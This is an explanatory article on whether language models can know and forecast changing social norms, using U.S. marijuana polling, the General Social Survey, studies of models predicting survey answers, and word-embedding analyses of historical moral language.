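# Can models that learn human norms from text anticipate how those norms will change?

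## What does it mean for a model to anticipate a shift in norms?

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text. People often praise, blame and complain in what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well learns in detail what they approve of and what they condemn. This knowledge goes out of date as attitudes change. In 1969, only 12% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that marijuana use should be legal. The share had reached 70% by 2023 and slipped to 64% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026). A model trained on everything Americans had written by 1969 would have had ample evidence that the country opposed legalisation. Researchers have begun to ask whether such a model could also have predicted how opinion would change.

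### Norms, values and attitudes

A norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour to approve or condemn. Many American families, for example, have a norm against smoking cannabis in front of the children, regardless of state law. A value is a broad and fairly stable view of what matters, from which many judgements follow. Someone who strongly values personal liberty will probably oppose drug prohibition, and perhaps seat-belt laws too. An attitude is one person's favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a cannabis shop on the high street.

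Surveys mostly measure attitudes. Researchers then infer a norm from how attitudes are distributed across a group, and a value from how one person's attitudes fit together. Both inferences can be wrong. A voter who has always cared most about public safety may switch sides on marijuana after deciding that prohibition made the streets more dangerous. This changes the voter's attitude but not the value behind it. People can also support legalising a behaviour without approving of it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 21% of adults said that legalising recreational marijuana makes communities safer and 34% said less safe. Gallup found 68% support for legalisation in the same year, so most supporters must have had some reason other than safety, and some may well think poorly of people who smoke marijuana.

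People's behaviour can also move differently from their opinions. About half of American adults (51%) have tried marijuana, and 16% told the federal government's 2024 drug survey that they had used it in the previous month. *More Americans Are Smoking Marijuana Now Than Ever Before* (Angell, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that a record 17% of adults now smoke it, up from 7% in Gallup's first reading. But support for legalisation had fallen six points from its peak by Gallup's 2025 poll, so anyone inferring opinion from the smoking figures would have got the direction wrong.

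People also hold beliefs about what others approve of, and these can be mistaken. Suppose a man smokes at home and hides it from his neighbours because he assumes they would object, while they do the same for the same reason. They are all maintaining a norm that none of them supports. Such a norm can last for years and then weaken quickly once people learn what the others think. The usual legalisation question doesn't help predict this change because it covers only the respondent's own view. Written text mixes confessions about behaviour, opinions about behaviour, and remarks about what others think, such as "nobody round here minds".

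### How a language model learns from text

Training starts from a very large collection of text, such as web pages, books, newspapers and forum threads. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers with random values. It takes in a run of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

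A language model learns about norms without being told what a norm is, because information about norms helps it predict text. To assign sensible probabilities to "furious" and "amused" after "When her parents found the joint in her coat, they were", the model needs something in its parameters that tracks how parents react to marijuana. The best probabilities for a novel set in 1955 also differ from the best ones for a blog post from 2022.

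The training cutoff is the date after which no text went into the training data. A model with a cutoff in December 2023 could have learned Gallup's 70% figure but not the 64% figure. Unless someone pastes newer text into the conversation or connects the model to a search engine, its answers describe the world as it was at the cutoff or somewhat earlier. They may lag the cutoff because people write about any given month for years afterwards, so the training data has relatively little about the last few months.

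After this training, a model is good at continuing text but rather poor at answering questions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The source of the ratings matters for norms because the training text contains attitudes from many decades, while the raters are particular people working in a particular year. If a user asks whether it is rude to light a joint at a wedding, the text contains a 1960s answer and a 2020s answer, and RLHF pushes the model towards whichever one the raters preferred. Some developers replace part of the human rating with written principles that another model applies, but people wrote those principles at a particular time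 too.

The question arose in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want or value, because a system trained on present text and ratings may stay in use, or shape its successors, while its users' values change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that RLHF gives a system the moral blind spots of the people who supply the ratings, and that a widely used system could then feed those blind spots back to its users. They feared value lock-in, in which one period's values become entrenched and hard to correct, and gave the abolition of slavery as an example of the kind of correction it might prevent. They proposed progress alignment, which trains AI systems on how values change over time as well as on present values. They cite experiments in which opinionated language models altered users' beliefs, but only infer that the same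 will happen to a whole society and last.

### The General Social Survey as a record of change

Checking a claim about changing norms requires answers to the same question from comparable groups of people over a long period. For the United States, the main source is the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. The sociologist James A. Davis proposed it in 1971 as a regular check on social change that any researcher could use without cost or delay. According to NORC's *About the GSS*, its subjects include civil liberties, crime, tolerance between groups, morality and national spending priorities.

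Every two years NORC interviews a new, nationally representative sample, typically of about 2,500 adults who live in households and speak English or Spanish. *General Social Survey Competition*, the National Science Foundation's call for bids to run the survey, describes a face-to-face interview of 90 to 120 minutes, with 45 minutes for a core of regularly repeated questions. Since the core questions stay much the same, a large change in the answers probably reflects a change in the population, though individuals may not have changed their minds. Because each round has new respondents, a rise in support for legalisation could come from persuasion, or from older opponents dying and younger supporters reaching adulthood.

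Interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) have asked about marijuana since 1973, when 19% of respondents favoured legalisation. AP-NORC's *Support for Marijuana Legalization Continues to Rise* reports that support was 35% about a decade before the 2018 round, 57% in 2016 and 61% in 2018. Gallup's figures for 1973 and 2018 were 16% and 66%. Since two surveys with nearly the same question can differ by three to five points, a forecast of "support for legalisation" has to name the survey. The GSS also has a sampling error of two to three points, so a two-point miss is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

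Recent rounds call for more caution than older ones. NORC began collecting some answers online during the pandemic, and its *America’s Social Mirror* (2025) describes continuing experiments on whether web page layout or a visible "no opinion" option affects the results. Response rates have also fallen, and NORC weights the answers to match Census population estimates. However, a 2022 experiment found that the estimates did not differ according to whether NORC offered the web or the face-to-face interview first.

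The survey is also so well known that its past results are likely to appear many times in the training data of any large language model. Social scientists analyse it more often than any source except the US Census, according to NORC's *Media Coverage Highlights* (2026), and newspapers quote it constantly. This exposure helps a model describe past opinion. But researchers have also used the GSS to test whether models can forecast, and the exposure complicates any such test.

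### Five tasks that people confuse

Claims that a model "understands human values" can refer to at least five abilities: knowing present norms, following them as they change, forecasting their course, forecasting their course under a stated new condition, and endorsing the values it forecasts. Only the two forecasting abilities count as anticipation in the strict sense. A model may do well at some of the five and badly at others.

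Knowing present norms means accurately describing what a group approves of now. In January 2026, Pew Research Center gave 8,512 adults three options on marijuana, and 55% wanted it legal for medical and recreational use, 33% for medical use only, and 11% not at all. A model that puts support at 64% and one that puts it at 88% could both be right, because Gallup's question allows only yes or no, while Pew's 88% includes people who chose medical use only. A model succeeds if it matches the figures for the question asked, both for the country and for subgroups. Pew's subgroups are a fair test of this. Support for full legalisation falls from 63% among adults under 30 to 34% among those aged 75 and over, which most people would guess. The similarity between moderate and liberal Republicans (54%) and conservative and moderate Democrats (56%) is less obvious.

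A system can follow changing norms without predicting them. It only needs to take in new evidence and promptly revise its answers and, where appropriate, its conduct. In Gallup's 2025 poll, Republican support for legalising marijuana fell 13 points in a year, to 40%, according to Marijuana Moment's *Majority Of Americans Still Back Marijuana Legalization*. An assistant that told a Republican campaign in 2026 that about half its voters favoured legalisation would have failed to follow this change, even if the figure had been correct at its training cutoff. Success is measured by how closely the system's account matches the latest evidence at each date. Qiu and colleagues treat following and predicting as separate challenges, and argue that a system that only follows still tends to reinforce the status quo.

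Forecasting the course of norms is harder, as the marijuana figures show. At the end of 2023, a forecaster would have seen Gallup's series rise from 31% in 2000 to 70%. A straight line through those two points climbs about 1.7 points a year and gives roughly 73% for 2025. The naive baseline, which repeats the last observed value, gives 70%. The result was 64%, so the straight line missed by nine points and the naive baseline by six. A successful forecaster states a number, a date and a survey in advance, and comes closer than the naive baseline over many questions, because a single success could be luck.

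Even after the fact, people can dispute whether a norm has shifted. Morning Consult (2025), another polling firm, also found a decline, from 64% of registered voters in 2020 to 57% in 2025. Yet answers to Pew's three-option question have held fairly steady since 2019. A 2023 prediction of little change would look wrong on Gallup's figures but right on Pew's.

A conditional forecast predicts what people would think if a stated condition held. American drug law provides a current example. On 23 April 2026 the federal government moved medical marijuana from Schedule I, the most restrictive class of controlled drugs, to the less restrictive Schedule III. Marijuana for other adult use remains in Schedule I, and the hearing on whether to move it has stalled, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis And The Midterm Elections* (2026). One could ask a model to forecast support for legalisation in 2028 if the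 government also moves adult-use marijuana, and if it does not. Only one of these conditions will occur, so polls can check only one of the forecasts. No poll can directly observe the difference between the two, which is the effect of the change in the law.

Researchers have to infer the effect from comparisons, which are hard to interpret. Gallup recorded a ten-point jump in support for legalising marijuana, to 58%, after Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalise recreational use. Support fell to 51% in the next reading, so the jump is weak evidence that the new laws changed opinion. In 2023 Gallup found the same level of support in states where marijuana was legal and in states where it was not. This counts against a large local effect, though the states did not choose their laws at random and news from Colorado reaches people in other states. No such comparisons exist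 for a condition that nobody has lived through. If a cheap pill could end the effects of marijuana within a minute, a forecaster would have to consider why people object to the drug (driving, work, health, the sort of person they associate with it) and judge which objections the pill would remove. Success would mean predicting the direction and rough size of the change correctly, for sound reasons, and doing so again for other conditions once they come about.

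Endorsing the forecast values means treating them as the values an AI system should act on, and the forecast's accuracy cannot settle whether that is right. In 1995, 25% of Americans favoured legalising cannabis, and a perfect forecaster would have known that the share would be 58% twenty years later. A supporter of legalisation may well think that an assistant in 1995 should have advised people as though prohibition were already discredited, but presumably because prohibition seemed unjust to them, regardless of what later polls showed. In 2023, a perfect forecaster would have predicted a fall to 64%, and few people would conclude from this that legalisation was about to become a slightly worse idea. Endorsing the later view requires an argument that it deserves more weight than the present one, for instance because people had learned more about the drug in the meantime. That argument depends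 on why opinion moved, and a forecast can get the percentage exactly right without including the reason for the change.

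## How well do models trained on text know the norms people hold now?

A forecast needs an accurate starting point. A model that misjudged support for legalising marijuana in 2023 by ten points could have perfectly predicted the six-point fall that followed and still been further off than someone who just repeated the 2023 poll. Researchers have tested how well models know people's current manners, moral judgements, political opinions and choices between whole lives. The models do very well on American averages, less well on other countries, and rather badly on individuals.

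### Everyday manners in the United States

People rarely write down the rule about laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, so manners are a good test of what a model can learn from text. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues used 555 scenarios that pair 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to estimate the average American rating for every scenario, repeating each question five times and averaging the estimates.

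The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings, and the model's, were from the group averages. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68 points on average, less than any of the 555 people. The people could give only whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them after the researchers rounded its estimates. Three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) missed by 0.76 to 0.87 points, and each beat at least 98% of the participants. GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at ranking the scenarios but worse at placing them on the scale. Forecasting a survey percentage requires doing both well.

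This comparison favors the models, because they estimated the group's average while the people gave their own ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus counts as inaccurate, even if they know that others disapprove. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mainly reporting a shared standard and only partly expressing a personal preference. That seems right for belching at a job interview but more doubtful for kissing at the movies.

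A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, gave 320 people the same task as the models, estimating the averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Averaging people's estimates greatly improved accuracy because different people made different errors, but averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same ones. Combinations of people's and models' estimates were the most accurate.

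The original study had found the same problem. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, with correlations from .29 to .60. All four models rated kissing at the movies too favourably and mumbling there too harshly. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini estimated between 2.4 and 4.9. The researchers suggest that participants had hymns and scripture in mind, whereas the models' estimates fit someone reading a book during the service.

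Some of these errors may not last. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while the human average was 7.7. All three newer models came within about a point of that average. But as long as models share errors, agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among several people who have each thought about the question.

### Accuracy in other countries

All of those ratings came from Americans. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, and found that everyday norms differ between societies. Good results for the United States may therefore not hold elsewhere.

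In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 144 moral scenarios. The models' ratings correlated at .93 to .97 with the average ratings from 727 Americans. Half of the scenarios were new, so they are unlikely to have been in the training data, and the correlations for these were still .89 to .95. The correlations were lower on a survey of attitudes to family and gender roles in 32 countries, at .60 with national averages for GPT-4.1 and .50 for Meta's Llama 3.3.

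Geography explains only part of this drop. The models and questions also differed, and the correlations were still only .68 and .52 with all the countries pooled. The errors didn't divide neatly between rich and poor countries either. Japan and France were among the countries where both models did worst, while India and South Africa were among those where Llama did best.

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) did find such a divide in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before carrying it out. The Gallup World Poll had asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would do so. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness by an average of 29 percentage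 points. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to estimate how willing people in each country believed their compatriots were.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed by about 5 points when the prompt included each country's real willingness, and by 7.6 points when it gave only the country's name. With real willingness in the prompt, Claude's estimates of the gap between real and perceived willingness correlated with the survey's at r = .77. Part of that correlation is probably built in, because the same figure for real willingness enters both the true gap and the estimated one. Simple regressions, fitted to 80% of the countries and tested on the rest, did about as well as Claude. Including real willingness made some models less accurate. GPT-4o mini's error rose from 9 to 14 points because it gave that figure too much weight.

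All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users. Income per person accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, connected countries. Many of the countries with little text probably have few surveys too, so errors there are the least likely to be noticed.

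The survey's results appeared in early 2024, before the training cutoffs of three of the four models, so those models could have been recalling published figures. Powdthavee and Geiger tested for this by swapping country names while leaving the other data in place. The errors changed by less than a point, which suggests that the models were not recalling figures for named countries. But when they reversed the willingness figures, the error of Claude, the best model, hardly rose either, so it is unclear how Claude reached its estimates.

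### Why an average is easier to match than a spread

Suppose 100 people in each of two towns rate how acceptable it is to smoke cannabis at a wedding, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). A researcher also asks a model the same question 100 times.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 1.1 |
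| Town B | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The model gets both averages exactly right, but its answer differs from those of 60 people in Town A and everyone in Town B. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, whereas matching the spread (which the standard deviation measures) requires roughly the right share of people for every answer. The spread also matters for predicting change, because an argument that persuades only people in the middle could persuade 40 people in Town A and nobody in Town B.

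Real models give answers that are too uniform. When a researcher asks a model to answer as a member of some group, it tends to repeat that group's most common answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared the standard deviation of simulated answers with that of real ones. The typical ratio of simulated to real was between .49 and .63 in three datasets, but .99 in a fourth, the American National Election Studies.

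Models recover much of the missing spread in answers when researchers ask for the distribution directly. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 questions from a political survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each question and group, they asked the model 20 times to answer as one member, and separately asked it to estimate what share of the group would choose each answer. The simulated members often all gave the same answer. The estimated shares were closer to the real distribution than the simulated answers were in 77% of cases, and their spread was only slightly too wide.

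*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models were more accurate when they stated the shares than when they gave single answers, both on the GSS and on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. It measured the mismatch between predicted and real distributions, with 0 meaning identical. On the GSS, the models scored 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated the shares and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. The stated shares were less accurate on the World Values Survey, at about 0.04. The GSS result may be partly due to how often GSS figures appear in training text.

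A model's own answers can be a poor guide to the information it holds about the public. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls the first the model's "behavior distribution" and the second its "knowledge distribution". A forecaster should ask for the knowledge distribution, because the answers a model gives as a typical voter will probably leave out the minority whose growth the forecaster wants to predict.

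Even the better method left sizeable errors. In the study by Gong and colleagues, the average of the distribution GPT-4o mini stated was off by about 15% of the answer scale, or 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. That is more than twice the recent fall in support for marijuana legalisation. The errors were largest for conservative groups. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports a related bias in 11 models, which matched the judgements of younger and higher-income people more closely. GPT-4o mini is small and now fairly old, so newer models may well do better. The survey results also came out seven months before its training cutoff, which could have inflated its scores.

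A forecaster also needs to know when to distrust a model. Dillion and colleagues found that models could predict fairly well which questions divide people, but that the models' stated confidence predicted their errors poorly.

### Predicting one person's choices and beliefs

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences about whole lives, a broader subject than manners or policy. The researchers gave Americans pairs of short life stories, which varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 made the same choices. The researchers had not yet published the human results, so the model could not have learned them in training.

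GPT-5.4's choice between two stories correlated with a person's choice at .33, or .36 when the model reasoned before answering. Two people's choices correlated at only .22, which means that they agreed 61% of the time. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, without understanding them any better, if it picks what most people prefer. If 80% of people prefer story A, a model that always picks A agrees with 80% of them, but two people chosen at random agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The researchers estimate that true preferences split about 80 to 20 on average, and that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

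Respondents were also inconsistent, choosing the same story only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again about four weeks later. The model was more consistent, which made it a better predictor.

GPT-5.4's choices also implied exchange rates, such as how much income a longer life is worth. When the model answered immediately, its rates for longevity and for hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted individual choices slightly better, but these two rates were off by 50% to 150%. A model that predicts people's choices well may therefore not weigh the reasons for them as people do.

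It seems natural that a model would predict someone better if it had information about them. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared two kinds of information, using 5,775 members of a debating website. Nine fairly small models predicted whether each member would agree with a statement. The researchers supplied demographic details, such as age, education, religion and political ideology, or the member's earlier stances, or both. On a score where guessing earns about 50 and perfection 100, the models averaged:

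- 50.5 with no information about the person
- 56.0 with demographics
- 56.5 with earlier stances
- 57.8 with both.

Earlier stances helped a little more than demographics overall, but this varied by subject. Demographics were slightly more useful for politics (57.5 against 56.8) and religion (63.1 against 62.3), where beliefs follow group membership, while earlier stances were more useful for sport (52.3 against 48.4). The demographics included a member's declared ideology, which is close to a stance and probably narrowed the difference on politics.

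The gains are small either way, and other studies had similar results. Dillion and colleagues told Llama 3.3 each of 16,000 survey respondents' age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and its predictions correlated with their answers at only .28. Abdel Haq and colleagues added demographics and then an eight-item attitude questionnaire to GPT-5.4's prompt, and neither meaningfully improved its predictions.

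### Matching today's averages without knowing what moves them

Predicting current norms accurately doesn't require information about why people hold them or how they might change. A list of the 555 average ratings from January 2023 would predict those ratings better than GPT-4.5 did, but it would contain nothing about why Americans object to cursing on a bus or what might lead them to stop objecting. GPT-4.5 presumably holds much more than a list, since its training text included many arguments about manners, but its score doesn't show this. In the climate study, a regression with a few coefficients estimated people's beliefs about each other as well as the best model did, and the regression doesn't explain how such beliefs change.

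Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey of everyday norms with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Two models could match every present rating and still make different predictions about which behaviour people will tolerate next, if they had learned different things about why people object.

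## What does text record about norms that have already changed?

A model that forecasts how norms will change presumably needs to know something about how they changed before. Surveys cover only recent changes. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* dates the start of large-scale surveys to the 1970s. Gallup first asked about marijuana slightly earlier, but there are no polls of Americans' views on slavery from 1820. Books, plays and newspapers go back much further, and language models train on many of them. Researchers have mostly used a simpler tool than a language model to study what this text records.

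### Measuring the company a word keeps

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents how people use a word. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (Leach, Kitchin and Sutton, 2023) explains how a program produces these numbers. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make better predictions, as in the training of a language model, but it predicts each word from the few words on either side. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "fork" and "knife", end up with similar numbers.

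The numbers work like coordinates, so each word has a direction in space. Researchers compare two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and -1 if they are opposite. Nobody gives the program information about social attitudes, but if writers keep placing "dad" near "office" and "mom" near "kitchen", the coordinates will reflect that habit.

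To study change, researchers build a separate embedding from each decade's text. Each embedding starts from random numbers, so its coordinates have an arbitrary orientation. Researchers therefore align the embeddings by rotating them before comparing a word across decades.

The results match outside evidence fairly well. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men in every decade from 1910 to 1990. These scores correlated with the share of women in each occupation in the US census, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same share in every decade. They also compared the positions of 230 adjectives with ratings from 1977 and 1990 of how strongly people associated each one with men or women, and again found a clear correlation.

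The embeddings seem to reflect stereotypes more than facts. In a test on modern news text, Garg and colleagues predicted the scores using both the real share of women in an occupation and people's ratings of how stereotypically female it was. When the two were used together, only the ratings were a significant predictor. This is encouraging for studying norms, because norms also depend on what people believe.

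### Following "slavery" towards blame

Researchers have extended this approach to moral judgement by using lists of words whose moral meaning is fairly plain. For a word such as "slavery" in a given decade, they first check whether it lies closer to morally loaded words ("cruel", "just") than to neutral ones ("chair", "Tuesday"), which is its moral relevance. If it does, they check whether it lies closer to words of virtue or of vice, which is its moral polarity. They can then find the nearest of ten finer categories, taken from a theory that groups moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation.

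The invented figures below show how this might work. Each is the cosine between "slavery" and the average direction of a list of words.

| | Moral words | Neutral words | Words of virtue | Words of vice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier decade | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Later decade | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the earlier decade, "slavery" is closer to the neutral words, as it might be if most writers mentioned it alongside cotton and shipping. By the later decade, it has become a moral word, clearly associated with vice. Writers were probably emphasizing cruelty if the nearest finer category is harm, or injustice if that category is cheating.

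One way to check the method is to hide the label of a word such as "cruel" and see whether the method puts the word back on the right list. Success would show that the method can sort moral vocabulary, but not that a shift in the position of "slavery" reflects a change in what people thought. Embeddings record which words occur together and capture little of what a sentence claims, so "slavery is a sin" and "only a fanatic calls slavery a sin" both pull "slavery" toward "sin". The position of "slavery" would also move if abolitionists published more while everyone's opinions stayed the same.

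Words can change meaning too. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* gives the example of "gay", which meant "cheerful" or "dapper" in the early twentieth century and had come to refer to sexual orientation by the 1970s. The early embeddings of the word contain almost nothing about attitudes to homosexuality, so a researcher who saw it drift away from pleasant words over the century would have little evidence that people had turned against homosexuality.

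### Has moral concern grown since the 1830s?

Leach and colleagues used embeddings to test whether people's moral concern has gradually spread to more of the world. They chose 84 words for family members, allies, marginalised people, outsiders, animals and the environment. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they calculated each word's average similarity to 18 words of concern, such as "compassion" and "help", and subtracted its average similarity to 11 words of indifference, such as "neglect".

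The scores rose modestly over time (standardised slope 0.12). They rose faster for marginalised people than for family and allies, and by the end of the period writers used about as much language of concern for marginalised people as for allies. The differences between groups were mostly larger than the changes over time. Family members scored highest overall and outsiders lowest, as one would expect if the measure works.

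Leach and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in concern, including that writers had become more positive about everything. Concern still rose after they controlled for positive language and for how often each word appeared.

A harder problem is that the books are an uneven sample. The main source, Google Books, holds about 6% of all books ever published. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* points out that editors, libraries, Google's policy and the popularity of genres all affect what reaches such a collection, and that the resulting bias can change over time. If libraries kept more sermons from one decade and more engineering manuals from another, the language of concern could fall without anyone becoming less caring. Leach and colleagues therefore used a smaller set of words to repeat the analysis on fiction alone and on a collection of American English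 with a steady balance of genres. The slope was 0.13 in both, so a change in genres probably doesn't explain the trend. These checks can't recover the opinions of people whom publishers ignored, because all three collections lack those opinions.

Other studies of old text have found different trends. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler, 2024) used embeddings to measure stereotypes of 58 stigmatised groups in English-language books from 1900 to 2000, and found no meaningful overall change in how negative the stereotypes were. *Increasing Negativity of Age Stereotypes across 200 Years* (Ng, Allore and colleagues, 2015) examined the words that appeared most often near terms for elderly people, and found that these words had become more negative.

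These findings are compatible with growing moral concern, because people can pity a group and still hold a low opinion of it. A charity appeal for "helpless old people" can express both. But the overall trend clearly depends on which groups and which kind of judgement the researchers pick. A model that had learned only that moral concern expands would poorly predict how people will describe the old.

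### Reconstructing the moral history of a word

Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, tried to connect old text more closely to what people had in mind. They started with an experiment in which people read a word and gave the first words it brought to mind. For "smoking", these included "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". The moral relevance of a word is the share of responses that are moral terms. With *T* responses in total, of which *P* are morally positive and *N* morally negative, its moral polarity is

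(*P* − *N*) / 2*T* + 1/2.

If "slavery" drew 100 responses, 55 morally negative, 5 morally positive and 40 unrelated to morality, its moral relevance would be 60/100, or 0.6. Its polarity would be (5 − 55)/200 + 1/2, or 0.25, where 0.5 means equal numbers of positive and negative responses and 0 means that every response was morally negative.

Because nobody ran this experiment in the 1850s, Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network on recent text, for which they also had people's responses. The network learned to estimate a word's moral scores from the words next to it and from a language model's representation of the sentences it appears in. They then gave it text from earlier decades, back to the 1850s, and reconstructed scores for more than 20,000 words and phrases.

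The network's estimates of moral relevance and polarity both correlated at about .67 with people's responses to recent words that were not in its training data. It also ranked 117 categories of words by moral relevance better than GPT-4o did (.74 against .57). But these tests cover only the present. The historical estimates assume that patterns of writing and moral associations were related in the 1850s in the same way as they are now. BERT, the language model that represented the sentences, was also trained on modern text, so the historical estimates may reflect some modern associations.

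The checks on earlier periods are less direct. The method scored names of diseases as more morally relevant than random words, which fits earlier research on how people moralise illness. It also gave countries and peoples higher moral relevance and more negative polarity during their wars than in peacetime. These results suggest that the method detects something real, but they don't measure its accuracy for any particular word in 1870.

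Even a real change can be hard to interpret. Ramezani and colleagues expected products to become cheaper as people came to see them as morally worse, because earlier studies had found that people will pay less for such things. They found the opposite when they compared *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 with American retail prices. The articles suggested some reasons, such as political rivalry and environmental worries over energy, that could have raised both prices and moral criticism, but they did not establish what had caused the criticism.

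### Language models trained on one decade's novels

An embedding gives each word one position, while a language model can complete whole sentences. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 popular novels, mostly bestsellers, from the 1950s to the 2010s. They further trained three existing language models separately on each decade's novels. They then had the resulting models complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is".

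The version of Llama 3 trained on novels from the 1950s made the chief executive a woman in 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the version trained on novels from the 2010s. References to same-sex relationships also became more common, rising from 2% to 12% on a prompt about a woman's fiancé. Both changes are in the expected direction.

Some of the other results are strange. The share of answers that made a mathematician Black fell from 28% for the 1950s to 6% for the 2010s. The researchers link this to the scarcity of Black scientists in contemporary literature. That might explain the low figure for the 2010s, but it is hard to believe that bestsellers of the 1950s had more Black mathematicians than white ones, as the answers would imply. Each percentage also comes from only 50 answers, so the fall was from 14 answers to 3.

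Answers that blamed Muslims for defacing a monument rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s, and the researchers suggest that this reflects attitudes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the figure had already jumped from 18% in the 1970s to 36% in the 1980s before falling back. With swings that large, it is easy to find a historical event that matches one of them.

A more basic difficulty with the method is that all three models had been trained on a huge amount of modern text before the novels. Madhusudan and colleagues report that "CEO" doesn't occur in their 1950s novels, yet the 1950s models still answered the question about a CEO. The researchers count this as an advantage over embeddings, which can't place a word that is missing from the text. But some of the answer must have come from the earlier training. The researchers argue that the novels are the main influence because all three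 models gave similar answers after training on them. For example, 69% to 73% of their answers made a nurse a woman. This is weak evidence, because the models' earlier training probably included much of the same modern text. Vintage models are designed to avoid this problem by training only on text written before a chosen date.

### Which moves first, text or opinion?

Old text would be especially useful to a forecaster if writing changed before public opinion did. This is plausible, since campaigners and novelists may take up a cause long before most people do. But writing could also lag behind public opinion, because books take years to write and publish, and established authors may keep the attitudes of their youth.

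There is little evidence on whether text changes before or after the norms it records. Garg and colleagues compared text and ratings from the same decade, which can show that they match but not which changed first. Leach and colleagues call the match between embeddings and surveyed beliefs over time "not strong". They found that language of moral concern in one decade predicted more positive language in later ones, while positive language did not predict later concern. But both measures come from books, so this is evidence only that one kind of language in books changed before another.

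Ramezani and colleagues compared their reconstructions with surveys and found that words gained moral associations as public concern about the same issues grew. This could happen whether the text changed before public concern, after it or at the same time. They also found that some political topics, including the economy and the environment, had higher moral relevance in the *New York Times* in years when a Democrat won the presidency. Most of each year's articles came out before the November vote, so the text came first. But the comparison covers only five elections, and an election result is a poor measure of a norm.

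Some evidence suggests that text changes before major political events. *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* describes a study by Martins and Baumard in which cooperative and generous values became more common in plays before the English and French revolutions. Leach and colleagues mention that words associated with slavery became more frequent in books before the American Civil War. However, public opinion may have changed before the plays did, and no survey exists to check. More frequent mention of slavery also doesn't necessarily mean more condemnation of it, because its defenders were writing books too.

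A proper test would use yearly text and yearly polls on one issue to check whether adding last year's text improves a forecast based on last year's poll alone. Embeddings built by decade are too coarse for this. An embedding built from all 2020s text, for example, would mix articles written before the recent fall in support for legalising marijuana with articles written after it.

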